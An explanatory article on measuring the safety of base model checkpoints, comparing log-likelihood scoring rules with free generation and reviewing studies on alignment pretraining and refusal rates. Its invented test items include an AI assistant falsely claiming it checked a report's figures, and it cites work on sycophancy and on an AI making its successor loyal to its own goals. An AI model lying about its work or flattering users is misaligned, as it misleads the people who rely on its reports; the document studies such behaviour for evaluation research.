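# Log-likelihood scoring and free generation in safety evaluations of base model checkpoints

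## What a base checkpoint is and why its safety is hard to score

A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A base checkpoint is one saved before the assistant training. Researchers test base checkpoints for safety by examining, for example, whether the model tends to be honest or deceptive, or whether it tends to refuse harmful requests or comply with them.

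Testers score the safety of a base checkpoint in two ways. In log-likelihood scoring, they measure the probabilities that the model assigns to answers they wrote in advance, and the model writes nothing. In free generation, the model writes a continuation, and a judge (a rule, a person or another model) labels it. The two methods can give different results for the same checkpoint, for reasons that start with what a base model computes.

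### Prediction and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which they can add up token by token. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean more likely text. A probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred has one of about −4.6.

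Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, over trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective body of data, often including question-and-answer material. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding responses that people or automatic graders prefer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to get the model used to long documents, all before post-training.

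Midtraining has made the word "base" somewhat ambiguous. The Olmo 3 midtraining data includes instructions with responses, worked reasoning, and Reddit threads that another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions. The term "base checkpoint" therefore covers both a checkpoint from early pretraining, which has seen only the exam questions that appear on the web, and one from the end of midtraining, which has trained on many more.

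### What a base model does with a question

A base model treats a question as the beginning of a document. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said the model might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at a pattern as if the request were text on a random web page (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). A page with one such request may well have others. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants.

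So a base model may follow a question with an answer, with more questions if the text looks like a worksheet, or with a rude reply if it looks like a forum thread.

To continue a forum thread well, a model has to capture something about the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who must work out the psychology of the characters. It gives a completion from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story in which Linda hopes her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job too and gives her a lukewarm reference. Nobody would conclude from David's disloyalty that the model is disloyal.

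The phrase "the model's values" is ambiguous for a base model because the same parameters will continue the speech of an honest person or a swindler, depending on the preceding text. Marks and colleagues consider it fraught to attribute beliefs or values to the language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to a character in its text. Researchers often call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across everything a given speaker writes.

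An AI assistant can also be a character. If the prompt describes an AI assistant and stops where the assistant is about to act, the model's probabilities are a forecast of what such an assistant would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) base their safety test in *Alignment Pretraining* on this idea, describing it as a measure of how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt conditions it to act as a particular persona. The idea also applies to post-trained models, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as adept at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, might say.

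Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, mostly for post-trained assistants, which some people suspect have goals that belong to no character. For a base checkpoint, which has had little training in anything except prediction, the predicted-character reading seems the safest. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a bad result may mean that the checkpoint predicts dishonest AI assistants, or that it treated the text as something else, such as a thriller or a badly printed quiz.

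### One honesty item, put three ways

Take an imaginary checkpoint and a small test of honesty. All the numbers here are invented.

> An AI assistant has written a sales report without checking the figures. Its user asks whether it checked them.

In letter scoring, the tester includes the answer options in the prompt. The prompt goes on to ask what the assistant replies, lists A, "No, I did not check them", and B, "Yes, I checked them all", and ends with "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities of the two letters. If A gets 0.31 and B gets 0.27, the checkpoint narrowly passes as honest. The tester does not count the remaining 0.42, which went to tokens other than the two letters.

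In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the options. The story now ends with "The assistant replies:", and the tester computes the log-probability of each full reply as a continuation. Suppose the honest reply scores −11.4 and the lie scores −9.8. The lie is then about five times as probable, so the checkpoint fails. Part of the gap could come from the replies' wording, since "Yes" may be a more common way to begin a reply. Testers can correct for such differences, and the corrections can also change the verdict.

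Free generation uses the same text as the cloze version, but the model writes the continuation. Out of ten samples, two have the assistant admit that it did not check and three have it claim that it did. In one it offers to check now, and in the other four the document moves on to something else, such as the user's boss walking in or a second exercise. A judge has to decide how to treat the five samples without a clear reply. The assistant lies 30% of the time if all ten samples count, and 60% if only the five clear replies do.

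The parameters were the same throughout. A refusal item has the same problem. If the prompt requests a phishing email instead of the sales report, and the two answers being compared are "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here is a draft", a base checkpoint generating freely may produce neither, only a list of further requests.

### Why anyone scores base checkpoints

Few people will ever talk to a base checkpoint. The best reason to score one anyway is that training data shapes dispositions, and scores from before post-training show the effect of the data on its own. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in what they contained about AI. They gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the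 AI's own goals.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The middle column alone would not be very convincing, since the synthetic documents described scenarios like those in the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question. The right-hand column is better evidence, because there the documents about aligned AIs still helped and those about misaligned AIs made no difference. The benefit also lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with the documents about aligned AIs chose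 badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary web text.

A good score at the base checkpoint does not guarantee that the model will remain safe after further training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override the motivation midtraining had taught, though its main experiments used one fairly simple setting.

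Developers also want to know when in training to add such data, and results differ. Tice and colleagues found that data added late moved the base model's score the most. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They scored the base models by free generation, having each one complete the beginning of a harmful prompt. The safest schedule depended on how the text was generated. Under ordinary sampling, introducing the data at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models. Under a search procedure that drops continuations likely to turn harmful, introducing it at the start did best.

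Minder and colleagues inserted first-person moral reflections into the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model, either from the first token or only in midtraining. After post-training, only the early version had different value priorities, but the late version was at least as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. They measured value priorities from log-probabilities and jailbreak resistance from sampled text, so the contrast between the results could come from the kind of safety measured, the scoring method, or both.

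A series of checkpoints can also show when a property first appears. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracked truth in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, less than 1% of the way through pretraining. It fell to 0.151 by the end of pretraining and 0.105 by the end of midtraining. The activations therefore contained some information related to truth very early in training, although a probe does not directly measure what the model would write.

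The last reason is that safety behaviour might shift suddenly as a model becomes more capable, and a developer who tests only the final checkpoint would learn of it late. Real training runs do show unexpected changes. Tice and colleagues report that the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, even though it was still receiving more of those documents. They have no clear explanation. Midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, meant to familiarise the models with the test format, and these could account for some of the change.

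### Public checkpoints, from Pythia to Olmo 3

Outsiders can do this work only if someone releases the checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each, and made public the training data and the order in which it was used. One of their first uses of the suite was to study gender bias.

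Biderman and colleagues retrained models of four sizes from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training, using the same data but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also reran the last 21%. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the pronouns. Both measures used log-likelihood scoring. On WinoBias, a set of questions about occupations and pronouns, they checked whether the more stereotyped pronoun had the higher log-probability. On CrowS-Pairs, they compared two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyping than the other, and checked which had the lower perplexity, which falls as a text becomes more probable. Neither benchmark was meant for models that generate text from left to right, so they had to adapt both.

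Bias fell on both measures. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. But the CrowS-Pairs score fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the model's bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Anyone who plots a safety score against training steps faces the same question.

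Pythia remains in use, but its models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens and had no midtraining. For a modern training run, researchers now turn to Olmo 3, which has 7- and 32-billion-parameter models and comes with all its intermediate checkpoints and data. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from Olmo 3 pretraining, from step 0 to step 1,413,814, alongside Pythia and OLMo 2. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from the base model through post-training. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after the first round of assistant training. It then rose in the next round and ended at 3.9%.

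The Olmo 3 developers also saw how much formatting can change a score. In trial midtraining runs, they used conversations with special markers for the start and end of each turn. The resulting base models kept producing the markers in their output, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the scoring program's failure to extract answers from the text.

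## How log-likelihood scoring works

Evaluators who use log-likelihood scoring must choose how to compare answers of different lengths, and that choice can determine whether a checkpoint counts as safe.

### The computation, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a base checkpoint assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to compliance after a request for a phishing email. The tester writes two replies, "I am sorry but I cannot help you write that dishonest email" and "Here is the email draft". All numbers in this example are invented.

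The tester first joins the request and one of the replies into a single text, and a program called a tokenizer then cuts that text into tokens. Joining them first matters because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so a reply tokenized alone can come out as different tokens. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) therefore tokenizes answers only inside the full prompt.

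The model then runs once over the whole text, predicting the next token at each position. Each prediction is based on the tester's preceding words, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, computes its answer probabilities this way.

Next, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the reply, takes the logarithms and adds them. The tokens of the request do not count. For the compliant reply:

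| Token | Here | is | the | email | draft | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −4.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 |

In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer a made of n tokens:

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Finally, the tester does the same for the refusal, which gets −18.0, and compares the two sums. The compliant reply's sum is 7.0 higher, which makes that reply about 1,100 times as probable. The checkpoint therefore seems more likely to comply than refuse, although the refusal is also longer, with 12 tokens to the compliant reply's 5, and every extra token lowers the sum.

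### Letter scoring and cloze scoring

Like the sales-report item in the previous section, the phishing item can take two forms.

| | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads | The request, then both replies with the labels A and B, then "Answer:" | The request, then "Reply:" |
| The tester scores | The letters "A" and "B" | The full text of each reply |

In letter scoring, each answer is a single token, so answer length doesn't affect the comparison, but spacing still needs care. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a published standard for testing base models, puts a space before each label in the list. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and a letter after a space as different tokens, and the extra space makes the letter in the list the same token as the letter being scored.

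Letter scoring also requires the model to connect each letter with the reply beside it, which early checkpoints usually can't do. Cloze scoring doesn't require this, because its text looks like any other text. Gu and colleagues trace the cloze form to the evaluation of GPT-3, which did much better with it. However, a cloze prompt doesn't include the alternatives, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense, and neither would a safety option such as "the assistant does something else".

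A hybrid method lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each. According to Gu and colleagues, its scores usually fall between those of the other two methods.

### Four normalisations, two verdicts

Testers can correct a cloze score for an answer's length or familiarity in several ways. In the table below, L is the answer's log-probability after the question, and L₀ is its log-probability without the question, usually after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". The refusal has 60 characters and the compliant reply has 24, counting the space before each word. L₀ is −19.0 for the refusal and −13.5 for the compliant reply.

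| Normalisation | Formula | Refusal | Compliance | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | −18.0 | −11.0 | Compliance |
| Per token | L ÷ number of tokens | −1.50 | −2.20 | Refusal |
| Per character | L ÷ number of characters | −0.30 | −0.46 | Refusal |
| Pointwise mutual information | L − L₀ | +1.0 | +2.5 | Compliance |

So the same checkpoint, with the same probabilities, passes under two rules and fails under the other two. Scoring rules also disagree on real models. *Consistency Without Alignment* applied the raw, per-token and mutual-information rules to the same items, and the rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% to 63.4% of the time.

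The raw sum has the clearest meaning, since it is the logarithm of the probability that the model, sampling freely, would begin its continuation with exactly this string. Each of the other three rules corrects a bias in the raw sum but introduces another.

### Dividing by length

Per-token scoring averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. It was the usual method for GPT-3, and safety researchers use it too. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether six post-trained models would agree with users' opinions in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that endorsed the user's view and another that refused or disagreed neutrally, then counted how often the endorsing reply had the higher per-token score. All six models favoured the endorsing reply more often in languages nearly absent from assistant training than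 in well-covered ones, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points.

Averaging log-likelihood over tokens can overcorrect for the bias towards short options. Once a model has seen the first piece of a long word, the remaining pieces are often almost certain, which pulls the average up. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) shows this on checkpoints of PolyPythia, a set of repeat training runs of the Pythia models. The test measures whether a model prefers the right verb form, and for some verbs the singular takes two tokens while the plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the average always favoured the two-token singular. *Consistency Without Alignment* similarly rejects the per-token mean for replacing a bias towards short options with a bias towards predictable ones.

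Per-token scores depend on the tokenizer. The research group EleutherAI leaves them out of its widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness because two models could give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores if they split text into tokens differently. The harness divides by the number of bytes instead, which for plain English is the same as dividing by the number of characters. Gu and colleagues consider the tokenizer objection irrelevant because the score only has to rank the answers to one question within one model, and a model has only one tokenizer.

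Gu and colleagues are right about a series of checkpoints from a single training run. When different models are compared, the objection is partly valid even if only the ranking matters. A second model could give both replies to the phishing request the same log-probabilities as before, but have a tokenizer that stores "I am sorry" and "but I cannot" each as a single token. The refusal would then have 8 tokens and a per-token score of −2.25, just below the compliant reply's −2.20, so the second model would fail where the first one passed.

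The same issue complicates one finding by Shah and colleagues. They report that sycophancy correlates with how many tokens a tokenizer needs per word in a given language, and they interpret this as a sign that safety training transfers badly to fragmented text. They may be right, but their score also divides by the number of tokens, so fragmentation itself could change which reply scores higher, though only if it lengthens one reply proportionally more than the other.

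Dividing by the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but it can skew comparisons between short answers. Gu and colleagues point out that "yes" has one more character than "no". Its log-probability is therefore divided by a larger number and ends up closer to zero. This slightly improved some models' scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. An honesty test in which the lie begins with "Yes" and the truth with "No" would favour the lie in the same way.

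### Competition between wordings

Pointwise mutual information addresses a different problem, which is that all the ways of saying the same thing must share a finite amount of probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A good model assigns high probability to "Bathtub", which isn't listed, and this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score highest, even though the model assigns more probability to the right idea overall.

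Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can change the result. When Holtzman and colleagues asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". In another example, about why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" had about −20. The second answer is just as good, but about 55 times less probable.

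This problem especially affects refusals, because there are so many ways to refuse. "I can't help with that", "No", "Sorry, that's illegal" and a lecture on password security all take probability from the one refusal the tester wrote. Ideally, the tester would add up the probabilities of all refusals and, separately, all compliant replies, but there are too many to list.

To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues propose scoring each answer by how much the question raises its probability. "Whirlpool bath" is rare everywhere, so its L₀ is very low, and subtracting L₀ cancels the rarity. Estimates of an answer's probability with no context varied wildly, so they estimate L₀ after a short prompt from the same domain, such as "because" for questions about causes. They compared the scoring rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Mutual information was best or joint best on 62.5% to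 86.7% of the datasets, depending on model size. With the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 58.0% with mutual information and 33.2% with the raw sum.

Mutual-information scoring did badly where an answer's wording alone helps show whether it is right. HellaSwag asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, and its wrong endings often read strangely even without the passage. Subtracting L₀ removes that clue. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% on HellaSwag with mutual information and 77.2% with per-token averaging. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may work partly because it resembles subtracting L₀. If most tokens are about equally common, the number of tokens in an answer is a rough guide to how improbable it is without the question.

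Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that mutual information penalises answers that would suit many questions. This matters for safety tests because a stock refusal fits almost any request. A checkpoint that had learned to predict refusals everywhere would have a high L₀ for them, so the rule would give it little credit for refusing a particular request.

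A tester can avoid some of these problems when writing the items. If the two replies have the same number of tokens and characters, the first three rules must pick the same one. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that the scored text stayed the same and only the text before it varied. The raw, per-token and mutual-information rules then gave exactly the same accuracy. In the same way, a safety tester could score one refusal after a harmful request and again after a harmless one. That would show how much harmfulness raises the chance of a refusal, but not whether refusal scores higher than compliance.

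### The OLMES comparison

Gu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of the four rules for base models, testing 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 10 multiple-choice tasks. The table shows accuracy in cloze form, averaged over the 15 models. It leaves out WinoGrande, where the scored text is the same for both options, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

| Task | None | Per token | Per character | Mutual information |
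|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
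| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 |

No single rule is best for every task. Mutual information scores 21 points higher than the raw sum on OpenBookQA but almost 13 points lower on PIQA. It was the best rule for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, while dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues therefore prescribe a rule for each task. They use mutual information for the three tasks whose answers tend to contain unexpected words (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), the raw sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande, and division by the number of characters for the other five. Averaged over the models, these choices score within about a point of the best rule for each model.

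All ten tasks test knowledge, reading or common sense, so each question has a correct answer, and the better rule is the one that finds more of them. Rules can't be compared this way on values items. The developers may hope for a refusal, but the test is supposed to measure whether the checkpoint predicts one, so choosing the rule that yields the most refusals would bias the test toward the result they want. A rule's success on science questions is also weak evidence of how well it measures refusals, because the best rule varies so much even among science questions.

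In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) don't judge scoring methods for base checkpoints by accuracy alone, but prefer those whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Across 26 models of 2 billion parameters, dividing log-likelihood by the number of characters did best in three of four languages, but only narrowly. When evaluating values, the first criterion is doubtful, because there's no particular reason to expect honesty to rise steadily as a model learns to predict text.

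Their work also shows how much such decisions can affect results. They ranked six Norwegian models, trained on different data, under two reasonable-looking setups that differed in question form, normalisation and several other respects, and the two rankings were largely the reverse of each other.

*Consistency Without Alignment* chose mutual information as its main scoring rule in advance and also computed the raw and per-token scores. This is probably the most defensible practice for a values test. If a finding holds under all the rules, the choice of rule matters much less.

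### What to report

The same log-probabilities can give several results. The last column shows their values for the phishing item, using raw scores. P is the probability corresponding to L, calculated as e^L.

| Quantity | Definition | Phishing item |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items chosen | Fraction of items on which the safe answer scores higher | Counts as 0 |
| Margin | L of the safe answer − L of the unsafe answer | −7.0 |
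| Probability among the options | P of the safe answer ÷ sum of P over all listed answers | 0.0009 |
| Answer mass | Sum of P over all listed answers | 0.000017 |
| Bits per byte | −L ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes in the answer) | Refusal 0.43, compliance 0.66 |

The share of items chosen is the easiest measure to explain and the one most papers report. It also discards the most information, because each item counts as 0 or 1 however close the two answers are. Qian and colleagues note that the probability of the right answer can rise throughout training without changing the accuracy until that answer overtakes the others. The margin shows this rise even before then. If the refusal's log-probability rose from −18.0 to −12.0 during training and the compliant reply's stayed at −11.0, the margin would go from −7.0 to −1.0 while the share of items chosen stayed the same.

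Probability among the options rescales the probabilities of the listed answers so that they add up to one. With two answers, it contains the same information as the margin, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers can also compute it from normalised scores, but the result is no longer a probability that the model assigned. On the phishing item, it is 0.0009 from the raw scores and 0.67 from the per-token scores. Without the rescaling, the compliant reply's mutual-information score of +2.5 would correspond to a value of about 12, which cannot be a probability.

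Answer mass is the share of the model's probability that falls on the answers being scored. It differs greatly between the two question forms. In the sales-report item, the letters A and B have a combined mass of 0.31 + 0.27 = 0.58, while the two phishing replies have a combined mass of about one in 60,000. Such a low mass is normal for cloze scoring, because any particular sentence is improbable.

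Wiegreffe and colleagues use answer mass to check whether competition between wordings could have changed a result. If the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, giving all of it to the runner-up would not change the winner. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would still win. The sales-report item fails this check, with 0.42 outside the options and a gap of only 0.04. The phishing item fails by a much wider margin, as almost any full-sentence item would.

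Listing the options in the prompt, together with a solved example, raises the answer mass considerably but doesn't always improve accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options substantially reduced accuracy for some models trained only to predict text, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT. A high answer mass shows that the model can identify which strings count as answers, but the model may still choose badly among them.

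Bits per byte scores a single text without comparing it to another answer. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, uses it because a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a model uses. Dividing the log-likelihood by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits, and lower bits per byte mean more predictable text. For plain English, the measure is the per-character score in different units with the sign reversed, so the refusal is again the more predictable answer. A developer could use it to track how predictable a set of refusals becomes during training, but the figure would also fall as the model got better at English in general.

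### Merits, and one large limit

Log-likelihood scoring takes little compute. The phishing item takes two runs of the model, one for each reply, and mutual information adds one more run for each reply. Sampling ten continuations of 100 tokens each would take a thousand steps, one per token, and someone would still have to judge the results.

Log-likelihood scoring needs no judge, which is a considerable advantage. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes what it calls the Key Problem of evaluation, which is that the same idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising it are the models under test. A fixed list of answers avoids this problem. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi et al., 2026) tests graduate mathematics with multiple-choice questions partly because checking free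 answers involves rough text matching or subjective judgement.

The scores are also repeatable. Nothing is drawn at random, so a second run gives the same numbers, apart from tiny differences caused by hardware. Gu and colleagues say these can flip an answer when two options are almost tied. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihood scoring by default where it is available, and does not pool the results with those from generated text.

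Getting log-probabilities is mostly a problem with commercial models. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies' interfaces do not reveal them. Anyone with the files of an open base checkpoint can compute all of its log-probabilities.

The main advantage of log-likelihood scoring for base checkpoints is that it works early in training. A checkpoint that cannot yet write a coherent paragraph still assigns a probability to every string, so a tester can follow the margin on the phishing item from the first checkpoint to the last. Shah and colleagues chose the method for a similar reason. Models often write broken text in languages they are weak in, and a judge could easily mistake grammatical errors for bad behaviour.

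Log-likelihood scoring compares only the answers on the list. A checkpoint may assign high probability to a refusal in other words, or to a question about what the email is for, but the test will still record either the listed refusal or the listed compliant answer. On the phishing item, the listed answers together account for about 1/60,000 of the probability the model assigns to all possible responses. Learning about the rest requires letting the model generate text.

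## How free generation is scored on a model that does not follow instructions

To score a checkpoint by free generation, a tester wraps each request in some text (the scaffold), has the model continue it, cuts off the continuation at some point and passes it to a judge. The score is the share of continuations to which the judge gives a particular label. Most of this is easy with an assistant, which answers the request and then stops. A base checkpoint often does neither, so every step involves choices that can change the score.

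### Scaffolds

The phishing request from the previous sections could reach the model in at least four forms.

| Scaffold | What the model reads | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The request alone | The model extends the request or lists more like it |
| Dialogue template | The request with the label "User", then the label "Assistant" | The model writes the user's next message as well |
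| Worked examples | Several requests with replies, then the phishing request | The model copies the attitude of the examples along with their format |
| Document opening | The first words of the email | A refusal has no natural place in the text |

Dialogue templates make a reply more likely, since conversations with assistants appear both on the web and in midtraining data. Some testers also add a description of the assistant to the prompt. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 base models with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It described a helpful and safe assistant that thinks before it responds. A model that is good at predicting text should predict more refusals after that description, so the score partly reflects the description. Zhao and colleagues compared these base models with versions midtrained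 on about 180,000 examples in a similar layout. The midtrained versions were therefore better prepared for the format, apart from anything they had learned about safety.

Tests of ability usually give worked examples to models that do not follow instructions. In *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave base models a few solved problems in a light template, with labels such as "Problem" and "Solution" and hardly any instructions. To find out whether a base model's score predicts how good an assistant it will become, they ranked six Llama base models and compared the order with that of the six corresponding assistants. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, the correlation averaged 0.412 when the base models got the assistants' instructions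 and 0.778 when they got the worked examples.

A solved maths problem shows the format without revealing the next answer, but safety examples are harder to write. If the example replies are refusals, they set a pattern of refusal for the model to continue, and if they are helpful answers to harmless requests, they set a pattern of compliance. A mixture of both is probably best, though its proportions will still affect the score.

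When the prompt is the opening of a document, the tester measures how readily the model continues harmful text. Sam and colleagues scored their base models this way, as did Li, Tang and colleagues (2026). *Beyond Safe Data* reports the latter's results on JB-Completions, a benchmark that recasts harmful requests as texts to complete. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and the ordinary base model produced harmful completions on 9.89% of items. The rate was 2.92% for a second model, pretrained on text with a short safety verdict after each passage, and 1.01% for a third version with added hints about how one passage leads to the next.

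A model can reach those low rates without refusing any requests. In the training text, an end-of-text marker followed every verdict of "unsafe", so the model learned to label harmful text and then stop. This behaviour is useful for safety, but it is different from declining a request.

Scaffolds can also differ between the checkpoints being compared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used a plain completion template for the Olmo 3 base model and chat templates for the later stages. The large fall in unsafe answers between the base model and the final Instruct model therefore reflects both post-training and the change of scaffold. The choice is understandable because a base model may never have seen the markers in a chat template, but running the Instruct model on the plain template as well would have shown how much the template mattered.

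### Decoding

Decoding is the rule for choosing each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random from the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. Sampling follows the model's own distribution only at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded.

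Most safety studies decode greedily, with one continuation per request, as Zhao and colleagues and the Olmo 3 comparison did. This takes little compute, but it works poorly for base checkpoints. A weak model decoded greedily tends to repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit. One continuation also isn't enough to estimate a probability. In the sales-report example, the assistant lied in three samples out of ten, but greedy decoding would give only one result, either a lie or no lie.

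Sampling avoids most loops but produces more nonsense, especially at high temperatures, and judges differ in how they label it. *Evaluation and Restoration* tests this on an Olmo 3 model after its first round of assistant training, using two judges on its replies to SORRY-Bench. A general-purpose model labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the benchmark's own judge decided whether each reply fulfilled the request.

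| Temperature | Unsafe, general-purpose judge | Request fulfilled, benchmark's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 0.0% |

One judge rated the model more dangerous at a temperature of 1.3 than at 1.0, while the other rated it less dangerous. *Evaluation and Restoration* attributes the 0.0% to degenerate text, not safer behaviour. An early base checkpoint may write degenerate text at any temperature.

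Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable. Two greedy runs of the same Olmo 3 checkpoint with the same settings gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0%, and only 63% of the SORRY-Bench replies were identical. A small numerical difference can change one token and therefore the rest of the reply.

### Stopping rules

Post-trained assistants end their replies with a special token. Base models may instead finish an answer, write a new question and answer that too. The judge reads all of this text as a single response. In a safety test, a harmful reply might be followed by a harmless question and its answer, such as a cake recipe, or a refusal might be followed by an invented request that the model fulfils.

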